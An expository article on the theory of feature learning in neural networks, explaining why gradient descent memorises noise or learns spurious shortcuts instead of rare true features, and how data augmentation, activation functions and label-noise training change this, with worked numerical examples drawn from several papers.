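# How neural networks learn noise and spurious features alongside signal, and how data augmentation changes what they learn

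## What are signal, noise and spurious features, and what does augmentation do?

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered copies or mixtures of its training examples, such as a photograph that has been flipped left to right, cropped or blurred. It is a standard part of training neural networks to recognise images, and it usually makes them more accurate on images they have not seen. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) still describes its theoretical role as only partly understood. Part of the difficulty in explaining why it works is that a network can label a training image correctly in several ways, some of which fail on other images.

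*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to decide whether a photograph contains a cow. Most photographs of cows also contain grass, so the network can get most of its training images right by detecting grass. It can then memorise each exception, such as a cow in a desert or a meadow with no cow in it. Similarly, if most of the cows face right, the network may learn what a right-facing cow looks like and memorise the few that face left.

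A feature is a pattern in the input that a network can learn to respond to. When the task is to recognise cows, a cow's appearance is a true feature, or signal, because it indicates the label wherever the model will be used. A cow facing left and a cow facing right are two views, and either is enough to identify the class. Grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it appears with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A background feature recurs across images but has no link to the label, as fences would if they appeared equally often with and without cows. Noise is anything unique to one image, such as its exact sensor grain. A network memorises an image when it uses that noise to fit the image's label.

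Shen and colleagues sort features by whether they are accurate (good or bad) and by how much they contribute to training updates (easy or hard to learn). The common view of the cow is easy and good, the rare view is hard and good, and grass and strong noise are both easy and bad. This scheme omits features that are both hard and bad, which matter neither to training nor to accuracy. Even a bold, plain pattern is hard if it appears in only three pictures out of ten thousand, because so few examples push the network towards it. According to the slides by Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar for *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, gradient descent fits the data with the easy features, good and bad alike, before it uses the hard ones.

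### How gradient descent trains a network

A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Standard training, often called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses gradient descent to lower the average loss on the original examples, without augmentation.

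Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network outputs a number F(x) whose sign is its guess. The margin, yF(x), is positive when the guess is right and large when it is right by a long way. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yF(x))). The size of its slope with respect to the margin scales the example's effect on the weight update. This size is 1/(1 + e^(yF(x))), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at 3, and below 0.01 at 5.

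The network that Shen and colleagues analyse is a two-layer convolutional network. It treats the input as a set of patches and applies the same filters to every patch. A filter is a list of weights w as long as a patch, and its response to a patch xₚ is the inner product w·xₚ, which is large when the two point the same way. An activation function ψ bends each response, and a fixed second layer adds up the results:

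F(x) = Σ ψ(w·xₚ), summed over all filters and all patches.

In their worked example, ψ(z) is z³/3 for responses between −1 and 1, and linear outside that range. Weak responses therefore contribute very little.

### The patch data model

Real photographs are too complicated for proofs, so the theory uses an artificial distribution instead. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) introduced the original version in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* to explain why accuracy improves when you average the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, ten such ResNet-34 networks scored 71.7% on average individually and 76.9% when their outputs were averaged. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that each network classifies its training images correctly but misses some of the views, and that different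 networks miss different ones.

Shen and colleagues simplify the model so that each example shows one view:

- There are K true features v₁, …, v_K, which are orthonormal directions in a d-dimensional space: each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.
- Each feature has a frequency ρₖ, the share of examples that show it. The frequencies add up to 1.
- An example has a random label y and consists of P patches. One of them, the feature patch, holds yvₖ, so the sign of the feature gives the label.
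- Another patch holds strong Gaussian noise ξ, drawn afresh for each example from N(0, (σ²/d)I). Its length is about σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls as σ grows.

The remaining patches can contain weak traces of features that point to the wrong class. Shen and colleagues need these traces only to separate their network from linear models, and for most purposes we can treat the patches as empty.

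The number of dimensions d is far larger than the number of examples n (the proofs assume d well above n²). Two random noise vectors are almost orthogonal in such a large space, so each ξ can identify its example. A spurious feature is another direction u, orthogonal to the true features, that appears in a larger share of one class than of the other. If the shares are equal, u is a background feature.

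A filter along v₁ + … + v_K classifies both training and new examples correctly. A filter along the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, classifies the training set almost perfectly but is useless on new examples. The network can represent both filters, so which one training finds depends on which grows faster.

### Learning speed, and why fitted examples go quiet

The learning speed of a feature is the rate at which the inner product between the network's weights and that feature grows during training. Write g for w·vₖ, the response of one filter to the feature vₖ. Near the start every margin is close to zero, so every example pulls with a strength of about 0.5. Only examples that show vₖ pull in its direction to any real extent. With the cubic activation, and neglecting small cross-terms from the noise, Shen and colleagues' calculation gives

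dg/dt ≈ ½ ρₖ g².

The network learns a view at a speed proportional to how often the view appears. From the same starting point, a view in half the examples takes 1/25 as long to learn as a view in one example out of fifty. The speed also rises with the square of the network's response to the view, so learning is slow for a long time and then abrupt, and one view's small lead over another grows.

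The same calculation applies to the noise in a single example, with ρₖ replaced by σ²/n. Only one of the n examples pushes the network towards that noise, but a large σ² compensates for this. Shen and colleagues prove that when the network learns the noise faster than a rare feature, it memorises the examples that carry the feature. For a spurious feature, ρₖ is replaced by the difference between the feature's frequencies in the two classes.

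This holds while the network has not yet fitted the examples. Once it classifies an example with a comfortable margin, the slope of the logistic loss for that example is close to zero, so the example barely changes the weights, whichever feature the network used to fit it. If the network already classifies a photograph of a cow on grass correctly because of the grass, the photograph contributes almost nothing to learning the cow. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

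*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. The gradient never reaches exactly zero, and Shen and colleagues do not rule out that their network would learn the rare views if it trained for longer, but they expect the gradients to stay small.

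### The families of augmentation

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) divides basic image alterations into geometric and photometric ones. The other common augmentation methods remove, combine or generate content.

- Shifts, crops and flips move the content of an image or mirror it, and leave its texture and colour alone.
- Blur and colour changes leave everything in place and alter fine texture, brightness or hue.
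- Cutout covers a random square of the image with grey. Mixup blends two whole images, and their labels, in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area.
- Generated images come from a separate model that has learned to produce new examples of a class.

Practitioners often combine several alterations. TrivialAug, a recipe used repeatedly in the experiments, applies one alteration drawn at random from a table of 14 and adds flips and crops. Augmentation can improve accuracy substantially. In the slides by Shen and colleagues, a small vision transformer reaches 75% accuracy without augmentation, 86% with a basic form and 96% with an advanced one. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, reaches 90%, 96% and 98% respectively.

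### Three explanations of why augmentation works

The simplest explanation is that augmentation supplies more data. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, with and without augmentation. They fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of images in each case, then used the curves to estimate how many extra real images the unaugmented network would need to match the augmented one. With 50,000 real images, TrivialAug had the same effect as adding about 100,000 more. Flips alone helped less at that size but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?* that vision transformers trained on 1.3 million images with augmentation and regularisation did about as well as the same models trained without them on ten times as many.

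The number of new photographs that augmentation can replace varies, though. When Steiner and colleagues moved to the larger dataset and kept the computation constant, augmentation and regularisation hurt all but the largest models. Geiping and colleagues found that replacing each image with a single TrivialAug version, which kept the dataset the same size, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. On deliberately corrupted test images, however, strong augmentation helped more than any number of additional ordinary photographs.

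A second explanation is that augmentation teaches the network invariance. A shifted or flipped picture of a cow still shows a cow, so the network should give the same answer. This explanation has the strongest mathematical support. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) considers a group of transformations that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Averaging an estimate over all transformed copies of the data then keeps its mean and can only lower its variance, so its expected error cannot rise under any convex loss. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) calculates how much invariance reduces the number of examples needed. To learn a shift-invariant polynomial of degree 3 on inputs with d pixels, an ordinary model needs well over d³ examples, while an invariant one needs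 well over d². For kernel methods, which compare inputs through a fixed measure of similarity, training on all the shifted copies is mathematically the same as building the invariance into that measure.

Experiments with trained networks partly support this. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. A model with the symmetries of space built in needed less data than a plain one. Augmentation closed that gap given enough passes through the data, but when data were plentiful, the symmetric model still performed better at every computing budget. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a model trained with augmentation missed a target that the symmetric model reached, but matched the symmetric model when its outputs were also averaged over transformed copies of the input at test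 time.

Real transformations seldom leave the data distribution exactly unchanged, and Chen and colleagues show that when the distribution changes, augmentation adds bias as well as reducing variance. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022) calculate in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* that common augmentations need tens of thousands of samples to estimate the average loss over them accurately. But Steiner and colleagues trained for 300 passes on their smaller dataset, which shows the network at most 300 versions of each image.

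Augmented networks can outperform networks that have the invariance built in, which is hard to explain if augmentation helps only by teaching invariance. Geiping and colleagues compared networks trained with flip augmentation to networks that are exactly flip-invariant by design. The augmented networks did better on small and medium datasets, and the invariant ones matched them only as the data grew. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that on molecules, too, the augmented model sometimes did better when data were scarce. Geiping and colleagues also built a task in which each class consisted of rotations of a single photograph. Random crops greatly improved accuracy on this task, even though rotating a photograph never produces a crop. Other augmentations, such as Cutout and Mixup, don't correspond to any symmetry.

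Shen and colleagues propose that augmentation works by changing how fast a network learns each feature. Flipping the photographs at random makes left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones, which raises ρₖ for the rare view. Blurring a black-and-white photograph removes most of the grass's fine texture but leaves the cow's outline, so the shortcut becomes harder to learn. Altering an image differently on each pass also disturbs its noise, which gives the network more noise patterns to memorise. They prove theorems about balancing the views and extend the idea to shortcuts through experiments.

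In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) derive a related effect for models with fixed features, where only the last layer learns. They show that augmentation both enriches the dataset and penalizes each direction in feature space in proportion to how much the augmentation makes the features vary along it. The enrichment resembles the "more data" account. The penalty is largest for whatever the augmentation changes most, which is close to what Shen and colleagues have in mind for grass. However, a model with fixed features cannot show one feature being learned before another.

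A random flip fits all of these accounts, but they differ on how the network treats other images. If flips taught a general mirror symmetry, the network would treat any picture and its mirror image alike. Shen and colleagues expect that the network learns to recognise cows facing either way but may still respond differently when a picture with no cow in it is flipped.

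## Why do networks memorise noise instead of learning rare features?

A network learns to recognise left-facing cows only if its response to that view grows large before its responses to the noise in the individual photographs do. Shen and colleagues calculate how long each kind of response takes to grow in the patch data model. Which grows large first depends on how many examples show the view and how strong the noise is.

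### The two learning times

The general version of their network uses the activation function ψ(z) = z^q/q for responses between 0 and 1, mirrored for negative responses and linear beyond ±1. The exponent q is a constant of at least 3, and the cubic activation described earlier is the case q = 3. The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation σ₀.

A filter's response g to the view vₖ starts at about σ₀, because vₖ has length 1. The equation for its early growth becomes

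dg/dt ≈ ½ ρₖ g^(q−1).

For q = 3 this is easy to solve, because 1/g falls at the constant rate ½ρₖ. It starts at about 1/σ₀ and has to come down to about 1 before the filter responds strongly enough to classify the example, which takes a time of about 2/(σ₀ρₖ). For larger q the quantity that falls steadily is 1/g^(q−2), and the learning time is of order

1/(σ₀^(q−2) ρₖ).

Now let h be the filter's response to the noise ξ in a single example, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. As before, σ²/n takes the place of ρₖ:

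dh/dt ≈ ½ (σ²/n) h^(q−1).

The starting point also differs. A vector of length σ overlaps with random weights σ times as much as a vector of length 1 does, so h starts at about σ₀σ. Large responses grow faster than small ones, and this head start shortens the time by a further factor of σ^(q−2). The network memorises the example after a time of order

n/(σ₀^(q−2) σ^q).

Both calculations leave out the small overlaps between random vectors, which can add up over many examples. Shen and colleagues estimate that these overlaps do not disturb the growth of the noise response if d is well above n², or the growth of the feature response if ρₖ is well above σ^q/√d.

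The factor σ₀^(q−2) appears in both times and cancels when we compare them. The network memorises the examples that show view k when

ρₖ ≪ σ^q/n.

Multiplying both sides by n shows that the number of training examples with the view, nρₖ, has to be well below σ^q. Adding photographs in the same proportions will eventually push a rare view over this cutoff, but adding photographs of only the common view will not.

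At the end of training, the filters add up to roughly all the views above the cutoff, plus the noise vector of each example whose view falls below it, multiplied by that example's label. The network has therefore learned the views above the cutoff, which help it classify new examples, and memorised the remaining training examples by their noise.

### A worked example

Take q = 3, σ = 4 and 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 facing right and 50 facing left. If we drop the constants and the shared factor 1/σ₀, the network needs 1/0.95, or about 1 unit of time, to learn the right-facing view. It needs 1/0.05 = 20 units to learn the left-facing view, and 1,000/4³, or about 16 units, to memorise the noise in any one photograph.

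At time 1, the network fits the 950 right-facing photographs. Its responses to their noise have grown by only about 7% and now almost stop growing, because these photographs contribute little gradient once they are fitted. The 50 left-facing photographs still contribute their full gradient, which strengthens the network's responses to both the left-facing view and the noise in those photographs. The noise response becomes large first, at about time 16. By then, the response to the left-facing view is less than five times its starting value. If σ₀ is 0.01, that response is below 0.05, and after the cubic activation it adds less than 0.0001 to the network's output.

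A new photograph of a left-facing cow contains none of the noise the network memorised. The network's answer depends on how its weights happen to respond to the photograph's own noise, so it is right about half the time.

Modest changes to the noise or the number of photographs reverse the order:

| Setting | Right-facing view (95%) | Noise of one photograph | Left-facing view (5%) | Left-facing photographs |
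| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 1,000, σ = 4 | 1 | 16 | 20 | network memorises them |
| n = 1,000, σ = 3 | 1 | 37 | 20 | network learns the view |
| n = 2,000, σ = 4 | 1 | 31 | 20 | network learns the view |

The constants we dropped, or a lucky set of starting weights, could easily reverse the gap between 16 and 20 in a real run, so a proof needs a much wider gap.

### What Shen and colleagues prove

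Theorem 3 of Shen and colleagues is a guarantee about standard training. It applies in the limit where the dimension d grows and the other quantities change with it, under these conditions:

- The first view is common: ρ₁ stays above a fixed constant. Every other view is rare, with nρₖ far below σ^q.
- σ^q grows without limit but stays far below n. The network therefore learns the common view before it memorises any noise.
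- σ₀ is far below 1/σ, so the untrained network's outputs are close to zero.
- nK is far below σ₀^(q−1) σ^(q−1) √d, which keeps the overlaps between random vectors negligible.

The theorem also assumes small steps, a number of filters C proportional to log d, and very weak traces of wrong-class features. With probability close to 1, the network then first classifies every training example with a solid margin after about n/(ησ₀^(q−2)σ^q) steps, where η is the step size. At that point, and at every earlier one, its error rate on new examples is at least

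(½ − O(1/√C)) × (ρ₂ + … + ρ_K).

The O(1/√C) correction shrinks as the number of filters grows. Apart from that correction, the network does no better than guessing on any rare view.

Many rare views can add up to a large error. In one setting that Shen and colleagues describe, the common view covers half of the examples and the other views share the rest equally. The network gets every training example right, but its error rate on new examples is at least about 25%.

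The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary image datasets. In that same setting σ is d^0.1, n is d^0.33 and K is d^0.06, so the ratio of σ^q to nρₖ is about 2d^0.03. For the ratio to reach ten, d would have to be about 10²³. The proof also needs d well above n², though Shen and colleagues believe that d well above n would be enough. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, meets neither condition, because it has 50,000 training images (n) of 3,072 numbers each (d). The theorem shows that gradient descent can memorise examples whose true features it could have learned, but not how often this happens with real photographs.

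Theorem 3 covers training only until the network first fits all its training data, so it also leaves open whether longer training would teach the network the rare views. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) largely answers this by proving that a similar network, trained the standard way, still does no better than guessing on rare views after any number of steps polynomial in d. This is plausible because the slope of the logistic loss on a fitted example falls exponentially as the margin rises. The margin therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time, and training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to it.

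### Why a linear model learns the rare view

Without the activation function, the model is linear, and training on the same photographs strengthens its response to a feature at a rate that does not depend on how strong the response already is. The left-facing view adds to the margin of a left-facing photograph at a rate proportional to ρₖ = 0.05, and the photograph's own noise adds to the margin at a rate proportional to σ²/n = 0.016. A contribution that starts larger does not grow faster as a result, so both keep growing until the model fits the photograph.

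Shen and colleagues derive the weights of the linear classifier with the largest margin, which gradient descent can find. The weight on view k is about 1/(1 + σ²/nₖ), where nₖ is the number of examples that show the view. In the worked example, this gives 0.98 for the right-facing view and 0.76 for the left-facing one, so each left-facing training photograph gets 76% of its margin from the view and 24% from its own noise. The memorised noise has little effect on how the classifier labels new photographs, because their noise is almost at right angles to it.

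With the cubic activation, by contrast, the stronger response increases its lead over the weaker one. In the left-facing photographs, the network's response to the noise starts four times as strong as its response to the view, and reaches full strength while the response to the view is still negligible. The network therefore fits each example almost entirely through either the view or the noise, instead of splitting it between the two as the linear model does.

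The network's cutoff is therefore much higher than the linear classifier's. In the worked example, the network's cutoff is σ³/n, or 6.4% of the photographs. With two views and σ² well below n, the cutoff for the largest-margin linear classifier is about σ³/(n√d). If d is ten million, that is 0.002%, or less than one photograph in a thousand. Non-linear networks can memorise at signal-to-noise ratios where linear models still learn the view, so augmentation has more to correct.

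The failure at this noise level comes from combining curvature with gradient descent from small starting weights, and curvature alone is not enough to cause it. Shen and colleagues also consider a non-linear predictor that involves no gradual growth of weights. It takes the q-th tensor power of each patch, a table of all the products of q of its entries, and averages these over the labelled examples. Its cutoff is σ^(2q)/√(nd^q), compared with σ²/√(nd) for the corresponding linear predictor, which averages the patches themselves. The non-linear predictor is worse than the linear one only when σ² exceeds √d, which for ten million dimensions means σ above about 56. At σ = 4 it would learn the left-facing view easily.

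The curvature that suppresses the weak early response to a rare view also helps the network by suppressing weak misleading signals. Suppose each image contains many faint traces of features from the wrong class, each of strength α. A linear model adds the traces up, and in some images their total exceeds the true feature. Shen and colleagues prove that every linear classifier then misclassifies a certain share of the data. The cubic activation shrinks each trace from α to α³/3, so a non-linear network can classify all the data correctly.

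### When is overfitting harmless?

Large networks often reach almost perfect accuracy on their training data and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens in a patch model with a single true feature. Each input has one patch containing yμ, where y is the label and μ is the signal, and another containing Gaussian noise with variance σₚ² in each coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of μ divided by σₚ√d, the typical length of the noise. The activation function raises the positive part of each filter's response to a power q greater than 2.

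Up to logarithmic factors, there are two outcomes:

- If n × SNR^q is above 1, the network learns the signal. Its training loss falls to any chosen ε, and its test loss is at most 6ε + e^(−n²).
- If n × SNR^q is below 1, the training loss falls just as far, but the network memorises noise and its test loss stays above a fixed constant.

A narrow band between the two remains uncharacterised. If the signal has length 1 and the noise has length σ, then n × SNR^q equals n/σ^q, which is Shen and colleagues' cutoff for a view that appears in every example. In the worked example, this is about 16 for the full set of photographs and 0.8 for the 50 left-facing photographs alone, which puts the left-facing ones just on the harmful side.

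To prove this, Cao and colleagues write each filter as the sum of its starting value, a multiple of the signal, and a multiple of each training example's noise. They then track these multiples through two stages of training. At first, each example's weight in the gradient stays roughly constant, and either the signal or the noise grows to full size while the other stays near its starting level. Later the gradients shrink, but the difference in scale persists until the training loss is close to zero. In the harmless case the network hardly memorises anything, so "overfitting" refers only to its near-zero training loss. The proof also needs a very large dimension d. For q = 3, d must exceed n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters, up to logarithmic factors.

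### How the activation function changes the threshold

In practice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative responses and leaves positive ones unchanged, is more common than a cubic activation. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to ReLU in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, and also assumed that a fraction p of the training labels are wrong. To fit those examples, the network has to memorise their noise.

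An active ReLU filter has slope 1 however strong its response, so a response does not grow faster as it gets stronger. The signal and the noise grow in a fixed ratio throughout training, as they do in the linear model. Kou and colleagues also show that the loss slopes of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other. The correctly labelled examples therefore outweigh the mislabelled ones, so the response to the signal keeps growing.

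The outcome now depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σₚ⁴d, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal. When n‖μ‖⁴ is sufficiently many times larger, the network's error rate comes close to p, the lowest possible. When it is sufficiently many times smaller, the error rate is at least p + 0.1. These bounds continue to hold during polynomially long training. In one simulation, Kou and colleagues trained ten positive and ten negative filters on just 20 examples with 100 dimensions per patch, a signal of length 5, unit noise variance and 10% wrong labels. Here n‖μ‖⁴ is 125 times σₚ⁴d. The training loss approached zero and the test error fell to 10%, the lowest possible, even though this network, unlike that of Cao and colleagues, memorised a good deal of noise.

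For a signal of length 1 and noise of length σ, the ReLU condition is that nd must be well above σ⁴. The simple averaging predictor has the same threshold for a feature that appears in every example. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) found the same threshold for a harder task. The signal patch combines two directions, a and b, and the label is positive when both appear with the same sign and negative when their signs differ. No linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on this data, but a two-layer ReLU network can learn it under the same condition on n, signal and noise that applies to linear logistic regression on much simpler data.

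Not all non-linear networks memorise earlier than linear models. The large gap Shen and colleagues found depends on an activation that is nearly flat around zero. The results of Kou and colleagues and of Meng and colleagues do not settle what a ReLU network does with rare views, because neither includes views of very different frequencies. Oh and Yun's network has an activation close to ReLU and still fails on rare features, though their accuracy guarantee relies on the noise containing a faint trace of a common feature.

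### Changing the training to suppress memorisation

If the problem is that noise grows too fast, a different training algorithm might slow it down. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study an algorithm that flips each training label with a small probability at every step. Their network squares the positive part of the response, and their data have the same two patches as Cao and colleagues' data. They consider the harmful side of the threshold, where the SNR is below about 1/√n.

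Standard gradient descent there brings the training loss as close to zero as we like, but the test error stays at 0.24 or more. With random label flips, the training loss never becomes small, but the test error falls to at most 2e^(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is much larger than n². In ordinary training, an example the network has memorised produces almost no gradient. When its label flips, the network's confident prediction becomes wrong, and the example produces a large gradient in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues prove that these reversals keep the memorised noise below a constant size while the response to the signal keeps growing rapidly.

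With augmentation, the network needs about 1/(n × SNR²) times as many steps to reach low test error as standard training needs to fit the data. Huang and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise of varying strength to the fine detail of the images. Random flips gave higher test accuracy than standard training at every noise level, and the advantage grew with the noise. This supports the idea that memorising noise keeps networks from learning the signal, although natural images rarely contain this kind of artificial noise.

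### Is memorised noise always useless?

In practice, large networks seldom fail as dramatically as the theory predicts at low signal-to-noise ratios. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, argue that the theory's model of noise is too simple. They cite experiments by Feldman and Zhang (2020) in which networks needed to memorise unusual examples to reach the best accuracy. Memorising noise could not improve accuracy in this way if the noise were unrelated to the label.

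In the model of Xu and Chen, the noise in each class varies mostly along directions typical of that class. For example, people distort a handwritten 4 in different ways from a 7, so a network that memorises one odd 4 also learns something about other odd 4s. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network can classify unusual examples in this way even when the main feature is weak, provided that the noise is correlated strongly enough within the class compared with across classes.

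The result is narrower than it appears because Xu and Chen define an unusual example as one whose noise strongly activates the trained network's neurons for the correct class. This definition already selects examples where memorisation is likely to help. Variation that is typical of a class is also partly a true feature, even if it looks like noise in any one image. Shen and colleagues' calculations still apply to variation that is unique to one example, but it is hard to tell how much of the variation in a real photograph is of that kind.

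### When more examples of the common view do not help

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of unbalanced views on artificial data. Each input was a row of 15 pixels with three channels each. One pixel held the feature, the values (y, y, y), and its position defined the view. The other pixels held Gaussian noise. One training set had roughly equal numbers of examples for every position, and a larger one added more examples, all with the feature at pixel 3. They trained a small convolutional network with ReLU activations on each set and tested it on balanced data. Training accuracy was at least 99% in every case.

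Every added example had a correct label and showed a true feature. Yet unless the noise was very strong, the network trained on the larger set did no better on the test data than the one trained on the balanced subset, and sometimes did worse. With very strong noise, the balanced subset could be too small for the network to learn any view, while the network trained on the larger set still learned the dominant one. In this experiment, the extra examples at pixel 3 did not help the network at other positions, even though convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position.

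The learning times explain why adding examples of the common view did not help, but not why it did harm. The added examples lower the rare view's share of the data and the weight of each example's noise in the average loss by the same factor, so the network still learns the rare view and the noise in the same order.

Xu and Chen's upper bound on the error for unusual members of a class rises as another class gains examples, because the larger class's memorised noise dominates. This suggests that the extra examples can do harm, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the error rises, and in the experiment the two classes stayed equal in size while the views became unbalanced. A simpler possibility is that the network came to respond too strongly to pixel 3. In a balanced test set, 14 out of 15 examples have only noise there, and a strong response to that noise could outweigh a weakly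 learned feature elsewhere.

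## Why are spurious features often learned first?

The noise in a photograph affects training only through that photograph, but grass affects it through every photograph that shows grass. Shen and colleagues therefore treat a spurious feature as noise that recurs. They sketch how quickly a network learns such a feature but do not prove a theorem about it.

Take the spurious direction u from the patch model, with length 1, and suppose that it appears in a share p₊ of the examples with label +1 and in a smaller share p₋ of those with label −1. Early in training every example pulls with a strength of about ½. A positive example that contains u pushes a filter's response to u, written s = w·u, upwards, and a negative example that contains u pushes it down. If each class has n/2 examples, the upward pushes outnumber the downward ones by (n/2)(p₊ − p₋). Dividing by n, because the loss is an average,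 gives

ds/dt ≈ ½ × ½(p₊ − p₋) s^(q−1).

This is the equation for a true view, except that half the difference between the two shares replaces ρₖ. The learning time is of order 1/(σ₀^(q−2)(p₊ − p₋)).

Equation (7) in the paper by Shen and colleagues has an extra factor of 1/n, and the learning time printed below it is n times longer as a result. The derivation does not support this factor, because the sum over examples that contain u grows in proportion to n and cancels the 1/n from the average. Shen and colleagues leave the factor out a few lines later, when they compare the sizes of the terms. With the factor, the network would memorise the strong noise in every photograph before it learned any shortcut.

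Suppose that grass appears in 90% of photographs with cows and 10% of photographs without them. The gap is 0.8, so the network learns grass as fast as a true view that appears in 40% of examples. On the time scale of the earlier worked example, grass takes 2.5 units, compared with 1 for the right-facing view, 16 for the noise in one photograph and 20 for the left-facing view. The network therefore learns the right-facing view first, but it uses grass to fit photographs of left-facing cows on grass before it learns the left-facing view. If cows instead had ten equally common views, each would take 10 units, and the network would learn grass well before any of them. A shortcut has this advantage over individual views because it accompanies every view of the class.

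### Strength and consistency

A shortcut can also be stronger than a true feature. If u has length r instead of 1, the calculation for noise applies, and the learning time falls by a factor of r^q. With the cubic activation, a shortcut that is twice as strong is learned in an eighth of the time, the same speed-up as increasing the gap eightfold.

These formulas assume that the shortcut looks identical wherever it appears. If the grass in any two photographs instead overlaps only partly, with an inner product of c, a training step on one photograph raises the response to the grass in another by only c times as much as the response to its own. With 400 such photographs in one class, the push towards the grass in any one of them is roughly 1 + 399c times what that photograph supplies alone. This multiple is 400 if the grass is always identical, about 200 if c is ½, and 1 if c is zero, which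 is no more than ordinary noise gets. A watermark or a scanner's imprint hardly varies, whereas cows differ in posture, colour and distance, so low variance favours the shortcut. Only variance among the examples that carry the feature matters here, since a feature that looked the same in both classes would be no use as a shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

A straight boundary is enough to use any of the features considered so far, but other features need a more complicated one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of it. For example, colour separates swans from bears with a simple boundary that fails on polar bears, while shape is more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary. Other researchers had already proposed that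 a bias towards simple functions explains why networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues argued that this bias can be extreme enough to cause failures.

They prove this for data with two informative coordinates, either of which is enough to classify every example. The first is +1 or −1, depending on the label. In the second, one class sits at 0 and the other is split between −1 and +1, so a straight boundary cannot separate them. The remaining coordinates are noise. After a constant number of training steps, a network with one hidden layer classifies almost all new examples correctly, and its weights on the first coordinate are larger than those on the second by a factor of about √d. The weights on the second coordinate barely move from their random starting values, because the updates from the two halves of the outer class cancel and the class at 0 contributes none. Making this coordinate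 stronger does not help, because the updates still cancel.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of the bias, based on networks whose predictions depend on only a few directions in the input.

Shah and colleagues shuffled features across test examples to find out which ones a trained network used. One dataset had a single linear coordinate and 249 complex ones. Each coordinate was enough to classify every example. Shuffling all the complex coordinates did not change the network's performance, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. Another dataset paired a handwritten 0 with a small photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a small photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

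The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and left the complex coordinates perfectly predictive. Networks trained on the complex coordinates alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. When the linear coordinate was included, networks reached only about 95%, and a search over learning rates and other settings did not improve this. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions without learning the complex features, much as the network in the patch model memorises left-facing cows.

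### Gradient starvation

When a network has learned a shortcut slightly better than the true feature, gradient starvation can make that gap large. As the shortcut raises an example's margin, the example contributes less to the gradient for learning its other features, including the true one.

Suppose a shortcut points to the right label in 90% of examples and the wrong one in 10%, and the network has learned it well enough to give margins of +3 on the first group and −3 on the second. The slope of the loss is then about 0.05 for the first group and 0.95 for the second, so the average push towards the true feature is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.14, down from 0.5 at the start. More than two thirds of that push comes from the 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. The network can also fit those examples by memorising their noise, so whether it eventually learns the true feature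 depends on how it fits them.

*Gradient Starvation* defines features as the main directions in a matrix that records how the network's output on each example depends on each weight. By its definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples they affect. The proof covers two classes and two features, and assumes an extremely wide network whose output is effectively a linear function of its weights.

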